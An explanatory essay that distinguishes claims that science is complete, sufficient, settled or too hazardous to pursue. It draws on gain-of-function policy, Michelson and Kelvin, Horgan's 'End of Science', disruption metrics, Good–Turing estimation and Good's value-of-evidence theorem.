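# Can science be said to know enough? Weighing discovery against the risks of particular research

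## What could it mean to say that science knows enough?

The people who fund scientific research mostly assume that more knowledge is better than less. Hardly anyone argues for ignorance in general, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* (2011), but almost everyone accepts it in particular cases. Courts keep some facts from juries, elections keep votes anonymous, and drug trials keep patients from knowing who received the placebo.

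The claim that science knows enough goes further than these exceptions. It means that some inquiry should end or need not begin, and people have made it about single questions, whole fields and science as a whole. Some of them believe that little is left to find. Others believe that a great deal is left, but that finding it would be too expensive or too dangerous. These beliefs need different evidence and would justify different decisions.

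### Four claims

A *completeness claim* is the claim that little of importance remains to discover in a field, or in science as a whole. A surveyor makes a small completeness claim by calling a town's street map finished apart from a few house numbers. In 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson made a much larger one about the principles of physics.

Someone who makes a *sufficiency claim* can admit that much remains to be discovered, but thinks that discovering it is not worth the cost or the danger. Suppose a car has a faint rattle, and a mechanic offers to strip the engine for $600. There is a one in ten chance that this will expose a fault whose early repair saves the owner $3,000; otherwise it will save nothing. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here the expected saving is $300, half the mechanic's price,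 so the owner does better to live with the rattle, even though its cause remains unknown.

A *settled-question claim* is the claim that the answer to a particular question is already good enough to stop investigating. A shopkeeper who counts the till twice, gets the same total and stops counting is making such a claim. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris made one on 3 May 1775, when its members voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle, the ancient problem of using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reports that the Academy had received more than three hundred such papers since 1686. The paper that prompted the vote came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, whose first attempt the Academy had severely criticised three years earlier. Nobody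 had yet proved the construction impossible. Ferdinand Lindemann completed that proof in 1882, confirming the academicians' judgement.

A *hazard claim* is the claim that a particular line of research should not go ahead because of the harm it could do, whatever it might reveal. (A *line of research* is a set of studies that pursue the same aim by similar methods, larger than one experiment and smaller than a field.) For example, nobody should look for a gas leak with a lit match. Finding the leak matters, and the match might well reveal it, but the match could also ignite the gas. The objection is to using the match, and soapy water on the pipe will find the leak too.

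### Why none of them entails another

Speakers easily move from one of these claims to another, but each can be true while the others are false. Suppose a survey of the birds on a small island is nearly finished. Looking for the last few nests may still be easy and pleasant, so it does not follow that the search is no longer worth the effort, let alone that it is dangerous. Some questions about the island's birds may also stay open for ever, such as whether somebody really saw a rare gull there in 1890. The owner of the rattling car makes a sound sufficiency claim even though the other three claims are false in his case. He does not know what is wrong with the engine, the question is open, and stripping the engine would hurt nobody.

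Settling a question also doesn't mean that its field is finished or that more work on the question would be harmful. Mathematics kept growing after the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempts to square the circle in 1775, and reading another attempt would have taken the academicians only an afternoon. Students repeat experiments with known results, which takes few resources, teaches them something and sometimes exposes a mistake.

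A person can object to particular research as too dangerous without objecting to its whole field, though people often hear the objection as a verdict on the field. Hank Greely, who directs a centre for law and the biosciences at Stanford University, told the magazine New Humanist in 2022 that he would not ban all research into teenage acne, but would ban acne research that made teenagers unknowing participants. Such a study would be wrong however much remained to be discovered about acne. It is even possible to call a science indispensable and still rule out part of it, as the US government did in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

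A hazard claim is hardest to distinguish from a sufficiency claim that rests on danger. A sufficiency claim depends on weighing a study's yield against its drawbacks, so a large enough yield would overturn it. A hazard claim does not depend on that comparison. Speaking to New Humanist, the philosopher Heather Douglas of Michigan State University discussed the experiments in which Nazi researchers immersed Polish prisoners in cold water until they died. She called the resulting knowledge of hypothermia "incredibly useful" but said that nothing could justify the sacrifice. Her position is consistent whether or not the data are as good as she thinks, because she rejects the experiments despite rating their findings highly.

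### Harm by accident and harm by misuse

Research can do harm while it is going on, or later, when somebody uses what it produced. A precaution against one kind of harm is often useless against the other.

*Dual-use research* is research that is meant to do good but whose results or materials could also be used to do harm. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives the example of brain imaging, which helps doctors diagnose patients and might one day help interrogators violate a prisoner's privacy. Almost any research is dual-use under a broad enough definition, so policy debates usually concern studies whose misuse would do exceptionally severe harm.

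*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or enhanced property. The dispute is about research that makes pathogens, the agents that cause disease, more dangerous. The best-known case is a pair of studies from 2012 that produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, explains that the researchers wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve on its own to spread from person to person.

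An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread or use of true information. Bostrom's everyday example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. The family would be safer if the burglar did not know these things.

The ferret studies raised worries about both accidents and misuse. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), defines an accident as an unintended occurrence that results in harm. For example, a worker might catch an experimental virus and carry it home. In the central case, misuse requires a person who intends harm and has either the organism or the knowledge of how to make it. WHO also recognises inadvertent misuse, in which someone applies research harmfully without meaning to. It uses *biosafety* for the containment practices that prevent unintended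 exposure and release, and *biosecurity* for the controls that prevent theft, unauthorised access and misuse.

Analysts can estimate the risk of a laboratory accident because accidents can happen only where the dangerous material is, and laboratories keep records of past infections. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used such records to estimate the chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic in one year of this work. According to Selgelid, they put that chance at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, and the deaths from such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. At the higher probability, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year; at the lower, it is a tenth of that. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, started from similar data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years.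 Both sides were calculating the same kind of quantity but disagreed about the probability.

There is no comparable record for estimating the probability of misuse, because it depends on what some unknown person will decide to do. Someone working only from a publication can also cause harm far from the original laboratory and many years later. Thicker walls and better air filters don't prevent that. Withholding a paper's methods section might partly prevent it, but Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. Withholding the methods also does nothing to stop a virus from escaping the laboratory.

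### How much the claim covers

Three of the four claims can be narrow or wide, and people who make wider claims should have to prove more. The exception is the settled-question claim, which by definition concerns one question. A hazard claim properly applies to one experiment or one line of research, but people stretch it to a field such as virology, and some would stretch it to all of science, which would make it a sufficiency claim about danger.

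One reason is that a critic who calls an experiment too dangerous needs to know only about that experiment, while a critic who says the same of a field has to know about every study in it or identify a danger common to them all. A field's name can be a poor guide to which studies are dangerous. For *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for "gain of function" in titles and abstracts and found about 20,100 papers. Nearly three-quarters dealt mostly with mutations in human genes and mentioned no microbes. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers with no experiments. A ban on all work that uses the term would cover about 138 other papers for each one that appeared to concern dangerous work. The team also concluded that most research meeting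 the criteria for danger does not use the term, so the ban would miss it.

Wide claims also do more harm when they are wrong, and the error is harder to notice. If a funder mistakenly stops one experiment, related work may still supply the answer or show that the fear was groundless. But if everyone abandons a field, nobody is left to find the mistake or to do any research that would have made the field safer.

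A ban can stop more research than its wording prohibits. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency took this to rule out all research on gun violence, and Congress did not clarify the law until 2018. Heather Douglas told New Humanist that the episode is one reason bans have to be "precise and targeted", known to everyone and open to challenge.

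However, scale alone does not determine who bears the burden of proof. A single experiment that could start a pandemic endangers people worldwide who have no say in it, so it is fair to ask the person proposing it to bear some of that burden.

### What the claim is meant to support

A claim about research is usually an argument for doing something, and the possible actions vary greatly in severity. The Paris academicians chose one of the mildest: they stopped reading attempts to square the circle, but anyone could keep working on the problem. Similarly, a completeness claim supports at most spending the money elsewhere. It gives no reason to forbid research or keep it secret.

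Hazard claims can support more, most plainly stopping the work for good. A *moratorium* is an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of research. It is usually temporary, so it delays the work without deciding whether it will continue. Influenza researchers observed a voluntary moratorium on gain-of-function studies from January 2012 to February 2013, after the controversy over the ferret experiments. In 2014 the Obama administration announced a pause in federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it studied the risks and benefits.

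Other responses let inquiry continue. Funders can redirect it, as in the example of using soapy water to find a gas leak. Evans (2018) argued in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that different experiments can promote the same values as a risky one, and found this point missing from the US government's funding principles. Laboratories can do the work behind stronger barriers. Scientists can also do the work but withhold some of the results. A US advisory board first recommended this for the ferret papers, then approved revised versions for publication in full.

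Thomas Douglas's distinction between resolving and escaping a dual-use problem helps to sort these responses. People *resolve* the problem by working out how others are likely to use the knowledge and then deciding whether to go ahead. They *escape* it by changing the circumstances so that the problem no longer arises, for instance by finding a way to block the misuse without losing the good uses. If they can escape the problem, a hazard claim may be correct about the experiment as first proposed without being a reason to abandon the question.

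### Two tests

The claim that science knows enough raises two questions. What would someone have to know for it to be true, and what would people lose if it were wrong?

Starościc's *Nicholas Rescher's View on Perfected Science* lists the four conditions that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher set for a perfected science: it would answer all its questions, give complete practical mastery, predict completely and never change again. Rescher thought this was out of reach. On his account, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, each answer supplies a presupposition for at least one new question. Scientists today cannot foresee those questions because they lack the concepts to frame them. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* gives his example that the ancient Romans could have predicted nothing about the effects of computers. The claim that science is nearly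 complete is weaker than a claim of perfection, since it means only that little *of importance* remains to be discovered, and the new questions might all be trivial. But anyone who makes this claim has to judge the importance of questions that nobody has thought of yet, and if that judgement is wrong, the loss is equally hard to describe in advance.

A sufficiency claim requires an estimate of both the value of what remains undiscovered and the downsides of finding it. If the estimate of its value is too low, people go without a treatment or a warning they could have had. A settled-question claim requires only an answer good enough for the purpose at hand, and a mistake is easy to correct as long as anyone remains free to reopen the question.

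Showing that something could cause harm is not enough to support a hazard claim. WHO calls a potential source of harm a hazard, and speaks of a risk only when the likelihood and severity of the harm have been considered. The risk then has to be weighed against the benefits, and WHO noted in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that no international standard exists for doing this with dual-use research. If a mistaken hazard claim is accepted, we lose the knowledge and any protection that would have come from it. Wrongly rejecting a hazard claim also causes a loss, which may be permanent, since a laboratory can run a postponed experiment next year but cannot recall a pathogen that has spread.

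## How have claims that a science was nearly complete fared, and could one be justified?

The usual evidence against claims that a science is nearly complete comes from physics around 1900. In the familiar story, eminent physicists announced that their subject was almost finished, and then Planck and Einstein proved them wrong. The story is roughly true of Albert Michelson but almost entirely false of Lord Kelvin.

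### Michelson and Kelvin

Michelson gave his address *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science* in early July 1894. According to Today in Science History's *A.A. Michelson Quotes*, he gave it at the dedication of a new physics laboratory at the University of Chicago, where he was head professor. He said it seemed probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". Further progress would come chiefly from applying them rigorously, which required exact measurement. He cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" who expected the future truths of physics to be found "in the sixth place of decimals". But he warned that it was never safe to rule out marvels greater than those of the past.

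In his 1894 speech, Michelson argued for good instruments. He said that two hundred years earlier only the most careful workmen had needed to measure anything smaller than a sixteenth of an inch, but that an error of a thousandth of an inch could now make an engine fail. He wanted more research and expected it to consist of more precise measurement.

He was more definite in his 1903 book *Light Waves and Their Uses*, where he called the possibility that new discoveries would ever supplant the fundamental laws "exceedingly remote". Physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron since his address, but he evidently saw none of them as a threat to the laws. He expected precise measurements to turn up apparent exceptions, and each exception to reveal some further fact or law at work alongside the old ones. He had good examples in Neptune, which astronomers found through small irregularities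 in the motion of Uranus, and argon, a new element in the air that Lord Rayleigh found by following up small anomalies in the weight of nitrogen.

Mercury's orbit was also irregular. The point where it comes closest to the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. By a comparison Michelson used, the yearly excess is about the apparent width of four pinheads a mile away. Astronomers looked for another undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity. In *The Edge of the Coffee Table* (1998), an online debate, the physicist David Wiltshire cited this case as the one warning to take from that period, that what looks like filling in a detail may turn out to be revolutionary. Uranus and Mercury had presented the same kind of problem, and nobody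 could have known beforehand which one would lead to a new theory instead of a new planet. Michelson accepted the outcome, and his *Studies in Optics* (1927) lists Mercury's orbit among the successes of relativity.

People often credit Kelvin with a blunter claim, that "there is nothing new to be discovered in physics now". According to *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021), the sentence appears nowhere in his writings and may be a garbled version of Michelson's. In April 1900 Kelvin lectured on two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was how the earth could move through the ether, the solid-like substance that physicists then thought carried light waves. The other was the equipartition theorem, by which every way a molecule can move or vibrate takes an equal average share of the energy. It gave wrong values for how much heat certain substances absorb as they warm up.

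Kelvin called the ether cloud "very dense". He gave the other cloud forty-five paragraphs in the published version, including results from an assistant who had simulated thousands of molecular collisions with shuffled cards. He ended by suggesting that physicists should perhaps abandon the theorem. Passon found thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular books, all inaccurate in some way. Several writers say Kelvin called the clouds small, which he never did. Passon thinks such changes make the arrival of modern physics look more dramatic. Kelvin was describing two serious unsolved problems, so he does not belong on a list of people who thought physics was complete.

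### Horgan's *The End of Science*

The science journalist John Horgan made the best-known modern claim that science was nearly complete in his book *The End of Science* (1996), and summarised it the next year in Edge's *Why I Think Science Is Ending*. He argued that scientists had already mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies and written a history from the big bang to human beings. He thought both were essentially true, so later scientists would add to them without replacing them. In his view, the questions scientists could still answer mostly concerned details, such as exactly when our ancestors began to walk upright, and nobody would ever answer profound ones such as what came before the big bang. He concluded that there might be no more "great revelations or revolutions", though applied science had much further to go.

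Whether a science is nearly complete depends largely on what counts as a revelation. Horgan called a theory fundamental to the extent that it applies widely in space and time, which makes quantum mechanics more fundamental than anything in biology. In *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?*, Horgan recalls that the biologist Thomas Eisner objected at a public panel in 1996, telling him he had equated science with the search for universal truths. Honeybee dancing and bat echolocation occur in only a few species, but Eisner thought that discovering such things helps keep biology alive. On Horgan's definition, no number of such discoveries could count against his claim.

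*krauss on horgan* (Krauss, 2016) offers three counterexamples from physics, all discovered since Horgan's book came out in 1996: the accelerating expansion of the universe, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. Two of them fit Horgan's thesis rather well. Theorists had predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and the Higgs boson in 1964, so detecting them confirmed existing theory. The acceleration, which astronomers announced in 1998, is a much better counterexample. It surprised almost everyone, and Horgan concedes that it comes closest to contradicting him. Physicists call its unknown cause dark energy and estimate that it makes up about two-thirds of the energy in the universe. The physics known in 1996 could therefore all be correct and still have left out most of what exists.

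Horgan's claim that the profound questions are unanswerable has had mixed results. He gave the name "ironic science" to speculation that can never converge on the truth because nobody can test it. His main example was string theory, whose strings are far too small for any accelerator to probe. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces by 2020, and he won. But some speculation of this kind has turned out to be testable. Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection describes how universes give rise to other universes. In the 1998 debate, he said that the discovery of a neutron star with twice the sun's mass would refute the version in his book. Astronomers reported one of about 2.01 solar masses in 2013, so that version failed by Smolin's own standard. Smolin also conceded some of Horgan's complaint, writing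 that certain quantum gravity researchers had enjoyed being able to speculate without fear of a test.

A narrower claim shows how much can depend on what counts as a principle. Horgan quoted the biologist Lewis Wolpert as saying that the principles of embryonic development were understood and "all that remains is to fill in the details". Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun had already described the first microRNA, found in a developing worm, in 1993. MicroRNAs are tiny molecules that control how much protein a gene produces. Most biologists thought the first one was an oddity of that worm until 2000, when Ruvkun's team reported a second that occurs across much of the animal kingdom. Ambros and Ruvkun shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. Wolpert's claim holds if microRNA is a detail rather than a new principle of development, but nobody had said in advance how to tell which it was.

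### Do people remember only the failures?

These cases are a poor sample of completeness claims. Michelson's prediction, for example, is famous because it failed. Suppose a hundred scientists in 1900 had each said that some topic was nearly finished, and ninety were right. Later writers would quote the ten who were wrong, because a correct prediction of no surprises is less interesting. Readers would then see ten claims that all failed, although the true failure rate was one in ten.

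Some claims of completeness that are cited as failures were never made. Kelvin did not write the sentence attributed to him. In another story, a US patent commissioner resigned in the nineteenth century because everything had been invented, but Horgan points out in an essay for Edge that no such official existed.

Some claims of completeness have held up. No explorer has found a new continent since Antarctica. In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley found a way to number the chemical elements by the electric charge of their nuclei, which comes only in whole units. That showed how many elements could exist between hydrogen, at 1, and uranium, at 92. Chemists filled the last gap in 1945, and that part of the list has not changed since.

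Another bias works in the opposite direction. If people stop working in a field because they believe it is finished, nobody makes the discovery that would have proved them wrong. Wiltshire feared something like this in Australia, where the University of Queensland had lost a third of its physics staff and the University of Tasmania half within a couple of years. He blamed short-sighted administrators for the cuts, but thought the belief that science was finished made cutting easier. The physicist Philip Anderson coined the term "Horganism" for that belief and, Horgan reports, worried that it would become self-fulfilling.

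The anecdotes can't show how often completeness claims fail. To measure that, someone would have to record the claims as people make them, including the unremarkable ones, and check them decades later. The anecdotes do show that a confident, well-informed expert can be wrong, and that the error may not be apparent at the time.

Horgan also objects that people who tell him "they thought so a hundred years ago" are assuming that science will keep advancing as it has recently. But modern science is only a few centuries old, and he thinks its rapid progress may be a fluke. That is a fair reply to anyone who says Michelson's error proves Horgan wrong. Wiltshire agreed that history was the wrong place to begin, and suggested listing the problems that are still open. For instance, Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose proved that general relativity breaks down under conditions that physicists think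 really occur, so at least the theory of gravity must be unfinished.

### Is discovery slowing down?

If a field were running out of things to find, discoveries in it should be getting harder to make. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the rate of growth that research produces, divided by the number of researchers, with an adjustment for their wages. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, they found that research productivity halved about every thirteen years.

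The result depends on measuring progress as a percentage. Doubling a chip's transistor count adds 2,000 transistors if it started with 2,000, and 50 billion if it started with 50 billion. Researchers whose productivity has fallen by this measure may therefore be adding far more than their predecessors did. Economic growth also depends on much besides discovery, and some discoveries, such as the age of the universe, hardly affect it.

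Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) took a different approach in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They used an index that treats a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. Let A be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. The score is then

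(A − B) / (A + B + C).

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and twelve cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means it only consolidated them. Across 45 million papers, the average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell largely because the number of other papers grew.

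Critics then questioned the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, and the paper gets a perfect score as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that many older papers owed their scores to such missing records, and that these papers accounted for most of the decline. The original team replied in 2025 that a significant decline remained after they allowed for these papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that scores also fall because reference lists have grown longer. A later paper is therefore more likely to cite both a work and its predecessors, which lowers the work's score regardless of what it contributed.

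Even a real slowdown would not show that little is left to discover. Discovery might slow because scientists need longer to learn what their predecessors found before they can add to it, or because funders prefer safe projects.

In mathematics, an answer can stay out of reach for centuries. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Later mathematicians proved this for many particular values of n, but nobody had a proof for all of them until Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994. A proof had been possible all along, but Wiles relied on methods developed after Fermat's time, many of them in the twentieth century.

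### Peirce, Mill, Popper and Stanford

Some philosophers have argued that completeness claims are suspect whatever the record shows. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, started from the premise that anyone who wants to learn must not be satisfied with what they already think. A person who declares a matter closed takes away other people's reason to look into it. Peirce concluded that nobody should block the way of inquiry. In his view, people block it when they say that something can never be known, or that a law has reached its final and perfect form, and Horgan comes close to saying both. Peirce's favourite cautionary example was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who said nobody could ever find out the chemical composition of the stars. Scientists were determining it from starlight within a few decades.

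Peirce also argued, in *§5. Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, that no measurement can show that a law is perfectly exact, because every measurement has a margin of error. Particles might stray from the laws of mechanics by less than anyone can detect. Peirce denied that anyone was entitled to say what they would find in Michelson's sixth decimal place.

A critic might object that if everything is open to doubt, inquiry has nowhere to start. *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, by Boyd, discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Peirce thought that real doubt comes from outside, usually from a surprise, and he dismissed doubts that people merely write down as "paper" doubts. He let scientists speak of "established truths" as long as they would give them up tomorrow if the evidence turned against them. The bare possibility of an undiscovered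 law is therefore a weak reason to look for one, while an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit is a strong reason. Peirce's rule also allows people to say that a field is probably almost finished, as long as they don't stop others from checking.

John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion in his defence of free discussion, *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility, because those who silence it treat their own certainty that it is false as absolute, when it may be true. He agreed that people have to act on their best judgement, but said they are entitled to trust a belief only because others have been free to attack it and have failed. His example was Newton's physics, which people could not have trusted so fully if nobody had been allowed to question it. Mill did not object to questions becoming settled, and he expected the number of undisputed doctrines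 to grow as knowledge advanced. His argument implies that the best support for a completeness claim is a long search that is still open to anyone, and that closing the search weakens the claim.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. He reasoned that anyone who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. If Popper is right, no one can support a claim that a science is nearly complete by listing the discoveries still to come and showing that they are minor. But his argument concerns the content of discoveries, and sometimes people can predict how many there will be without knowing their content. Someone with ten pieces of a jigsaw puzzle left knows that there are ten more to place, even without knowing what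 the picture shows.

Kyle Stanford's argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is harder to answer. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they have thought of. This leads them to the truth only if they have thought of the true theory. They have repeatedly overlooked theories that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin supposed that particles from all over a parent's body collected in its reproductive organs and shaped the offspring. He seems never to have considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If today's scientists are no better at thinking of alternatives, they are probably missing some too.

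One reply is that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives to accepted theories, because there are many more of them and each can make a name by overturning others' work. Stanford has answered that grant committees and peer review reward caution, which could make scientists more likely to miss alternatives. That dispute is unresolved, but his argument about missed alternatives is stronger for some beliefs than for others. For example, few people expect a better alternative to the circulation of the blood.

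### Can part of the map be finished?

Horgan asks his students whether our descendants will find our picture of the cosmos as wrong as we find Aristotle's. He thinks they will not, since Aristotle was mistaken about the cosmos and modern scientists, in his view, are not. The earth does go round the sun, and matter consists of elements such as hydrogen and carbon.

Horgan is right that a correct map stays correct, and even a revolution can leave most of the old map in use. Engineers still plan spacecraft paths largely with Newton's laws, because relativity gives almost the same answers at those speeds. But a map can be accurate and still have large blank areas. To conclude that there is little left to know, Horgan needs some way to judge how large those areas are.

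In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll defended a limited claim of completeness, that physicists already know all the laws that underlie everyday phenomena, from chemistry to the working of the brain. His argument starts from quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. Anything that affects the atoms in a person's body has to interact with the particles that make them up. According to the theory, any particle that interacts with ordinary particles can also be produced by colliding them, at a rate that physicists can calculate. Physicists have run such collisions and searched for new forces in other ways. Any particle or force they have missed must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived, too short in range or too weak in its effects to affect everyday life.

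Carroll leaves much outside this range, including dark matter, the inside of black holes and the first moments of the universe. The argument is weakest in assuming quantum field theory, which could have an alternative that nobody has thought of. But a replacement would have to match its predictions wherever experiments have confirmed them, much as relativity agrees with Newton at low speeds. Carroll's claim could therefore still hold, though physicists would describe the laws differently.

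Carroll's claim also doesn't cover most scientific work. In 4gravitons' *In Defense of Lord Kelvin, Michelson, and the Physics of Decimals*, a physicist says that the most important question in physics is what follows from the principles already known. Physicists cannot calculate exactly even how quarks are distributed inside a proton, let alone how a cell works. Similarly, a person can know all the rules of chess and still play badly. Carroll's claim is only about the underlying rules, so it gives a biologist no reason to think that biology is nearly complete.

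### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Carroll can say how thorough the search has been because he has a theory of what it would have found. Without such a theory, researchers can sometimes estimate this statistically. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one method for doing so while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose an entomologist catches 1,000 moths in a garden and identifies each one. Twenty of them belong to species that she has caught only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that her next moth will belong to a new species is the number of these single catches divided by the total:

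20 / 1,000 = 0.02, or about 2 per cent.

This is because 20 of the 1,000 moths are the only members of their species in the sample. Any of these would have added a new species if it had come last. If the moths arrive in random order, each is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one belonged to a new species is 20 in 1,000. The chance for the next moth should be about the same.

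The estimate is useful because it measures what is missing using only what she has caught, but it is limited as evidence of completeness. She can't infer from a 2 per cent chance how many species are missing, because one fairly uncommon species or hundreds of very rare ones could account for all of it. She also can't infer whether the missing species are important. The next new moth might be a minor variation on a familiar one, or a pest that strips trees across the county.

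Most seriously, the estimate assumes that she will keep sampling the same population in the same way. If she has been using a lamp and switches to sugar bait, she will attract some moths that ignore lamps. The first moth at the bait could have a 2 per cent chance of being new or a 90 per cent chance, and she cannot work out which from the thousand moths she caught at the lamp, because they are a sample only of moths that come to lamps.

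A new scientific instrument can reveal things that earlier ones could not detect. Wiltshire predicted in 1998 that gravitational-wave observatories would give a view of the universe "that we have never had before". Before 2015, astronomers found black holes formed from dead stars mainly by the X-rays that hot gas gives off as it falls in. The first gravitational-wave detection, in 2015, came from two merging black holes of about 30 solar masses each, heavier than any such black hole found with X-rays. A Good–Turing estimate, which uses past observations to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind, could not have covered black holes with no gas to heat if it was based on X-ray sources, however many had been catalogued.

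A new way of classifying known specimens can also upset the estimate. Microbiologists had studied methane-producing microbes for decades and classed them as bacteria. In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox compared the RNA of these microbes with that of other organisms and found that the methane producers belonged to a separate major branch of life, now called the archaea. Any earlier count of the kinds of microbe would have used the wrong categories.

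### Which completeness claims survive?

The safest claims of completeness come with a reason why nothing could have been missed. The list of elements from hydrogen to uranium is complete because nuclear charge comes in whole units and an element is known for every value in that range. The claim is safe only within those limits, since physicists have gone on to make elements up to number 118.

In mathematics, a proof can justify the claim that a subject is complete, but people can announce the proof before it is finished. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein declared that mathematicians had finished classifying them, but part of the proof was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand pages of work, and the classification turned out to be correct.

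Carroll's claim about the laws behind everyday phenomena is less certain than these because it depends on a physical theory, but he states its range and says what would refute it. If the entomologist's single catches become very rare, she can also make the modest claim that the lamp in that garden will seldom bring her a new species, but she should not say this of the garden as a whole.

Michelson's claim fails this test even without hindsight. He had good evidence for the principles physicists knew in 1894, but no way to estimate how many they did not know. Horgan has good grounds for thinking that much of the present map will last, but much weaker grounds for thinking that nothing profound is missing from it. For science as a whole, a completeness claim would have to allow for instruments nobody has built and categories nobody has thought of, and no one has found a way to do that.

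## When is it reasonable to stop investigating one question?

People can stop investigating a question once the answer is good enough for what they will do with it. A passenger may need to know only that the last train leaves after eleven, while the signaller needs to know the exact minute. Decision theorists can calculate whether another piece of evidence is worth having, starting from a proof about evidence that takes no resources to obtain.

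### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people betting on a horse should use everything they know about the race, when they could also work out the probability correctly from only some of it. I. J. Good replied in 1967 by proving that the best choice after seeing free evidence has an expected value at least as high as the best choice now. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

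One of Hosiasson's examples was a photographer who can take pictures in a country town on Sunday only if the weather is fine. Suppose the trip gains him 60 in fine weather and loses him 40 in rain, the two are equally likely, and staying at home is worth 0. The expected value of going is half of 60 minus half of 40, or 10. If he can first read a free forecast that is always right, he goes only when the weather will be fine. This removes the expected loss of 20 from rain and raises his expected value from 10 to 30.

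Good's proof applies the same reasoning to any number of actions and results. Let V(a, e) be the probability of the result e, multiplied by the expected value of the action a given that result. Someone who acts without looking must choose one action to cover every result. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result separately. The proof compares the two:

Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e)

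Someone who looks at the evidence before deciding can't expect to do worse than someone who doesn't, because they can still choose the same action every time. The two can expect to do equally well when one action is best whatever the result. So evidence that could not change a decision has no value for that decision.

The theorem is about expected value, so evidence that was reasonable to seek can still mislead, even when it is true. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining, which raises the average value of going out to 10. She goes out, finds that it is windy and gets 6 instead of 8.

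### The theorem's conditions

The evidence has to come without expense or other burdens, such as delay or harm. A medical trial can take years, and some of its patients receive the worse treatment. Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be used again.

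The theorem also applies only to people who expect to revise their probabilities correctly on the evidence and then choose the best action. Someone who knows that an alarming test result would make him panic may be better off without it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list a further condition, that the choice of action must not change the probabilities of the possible states of the world.

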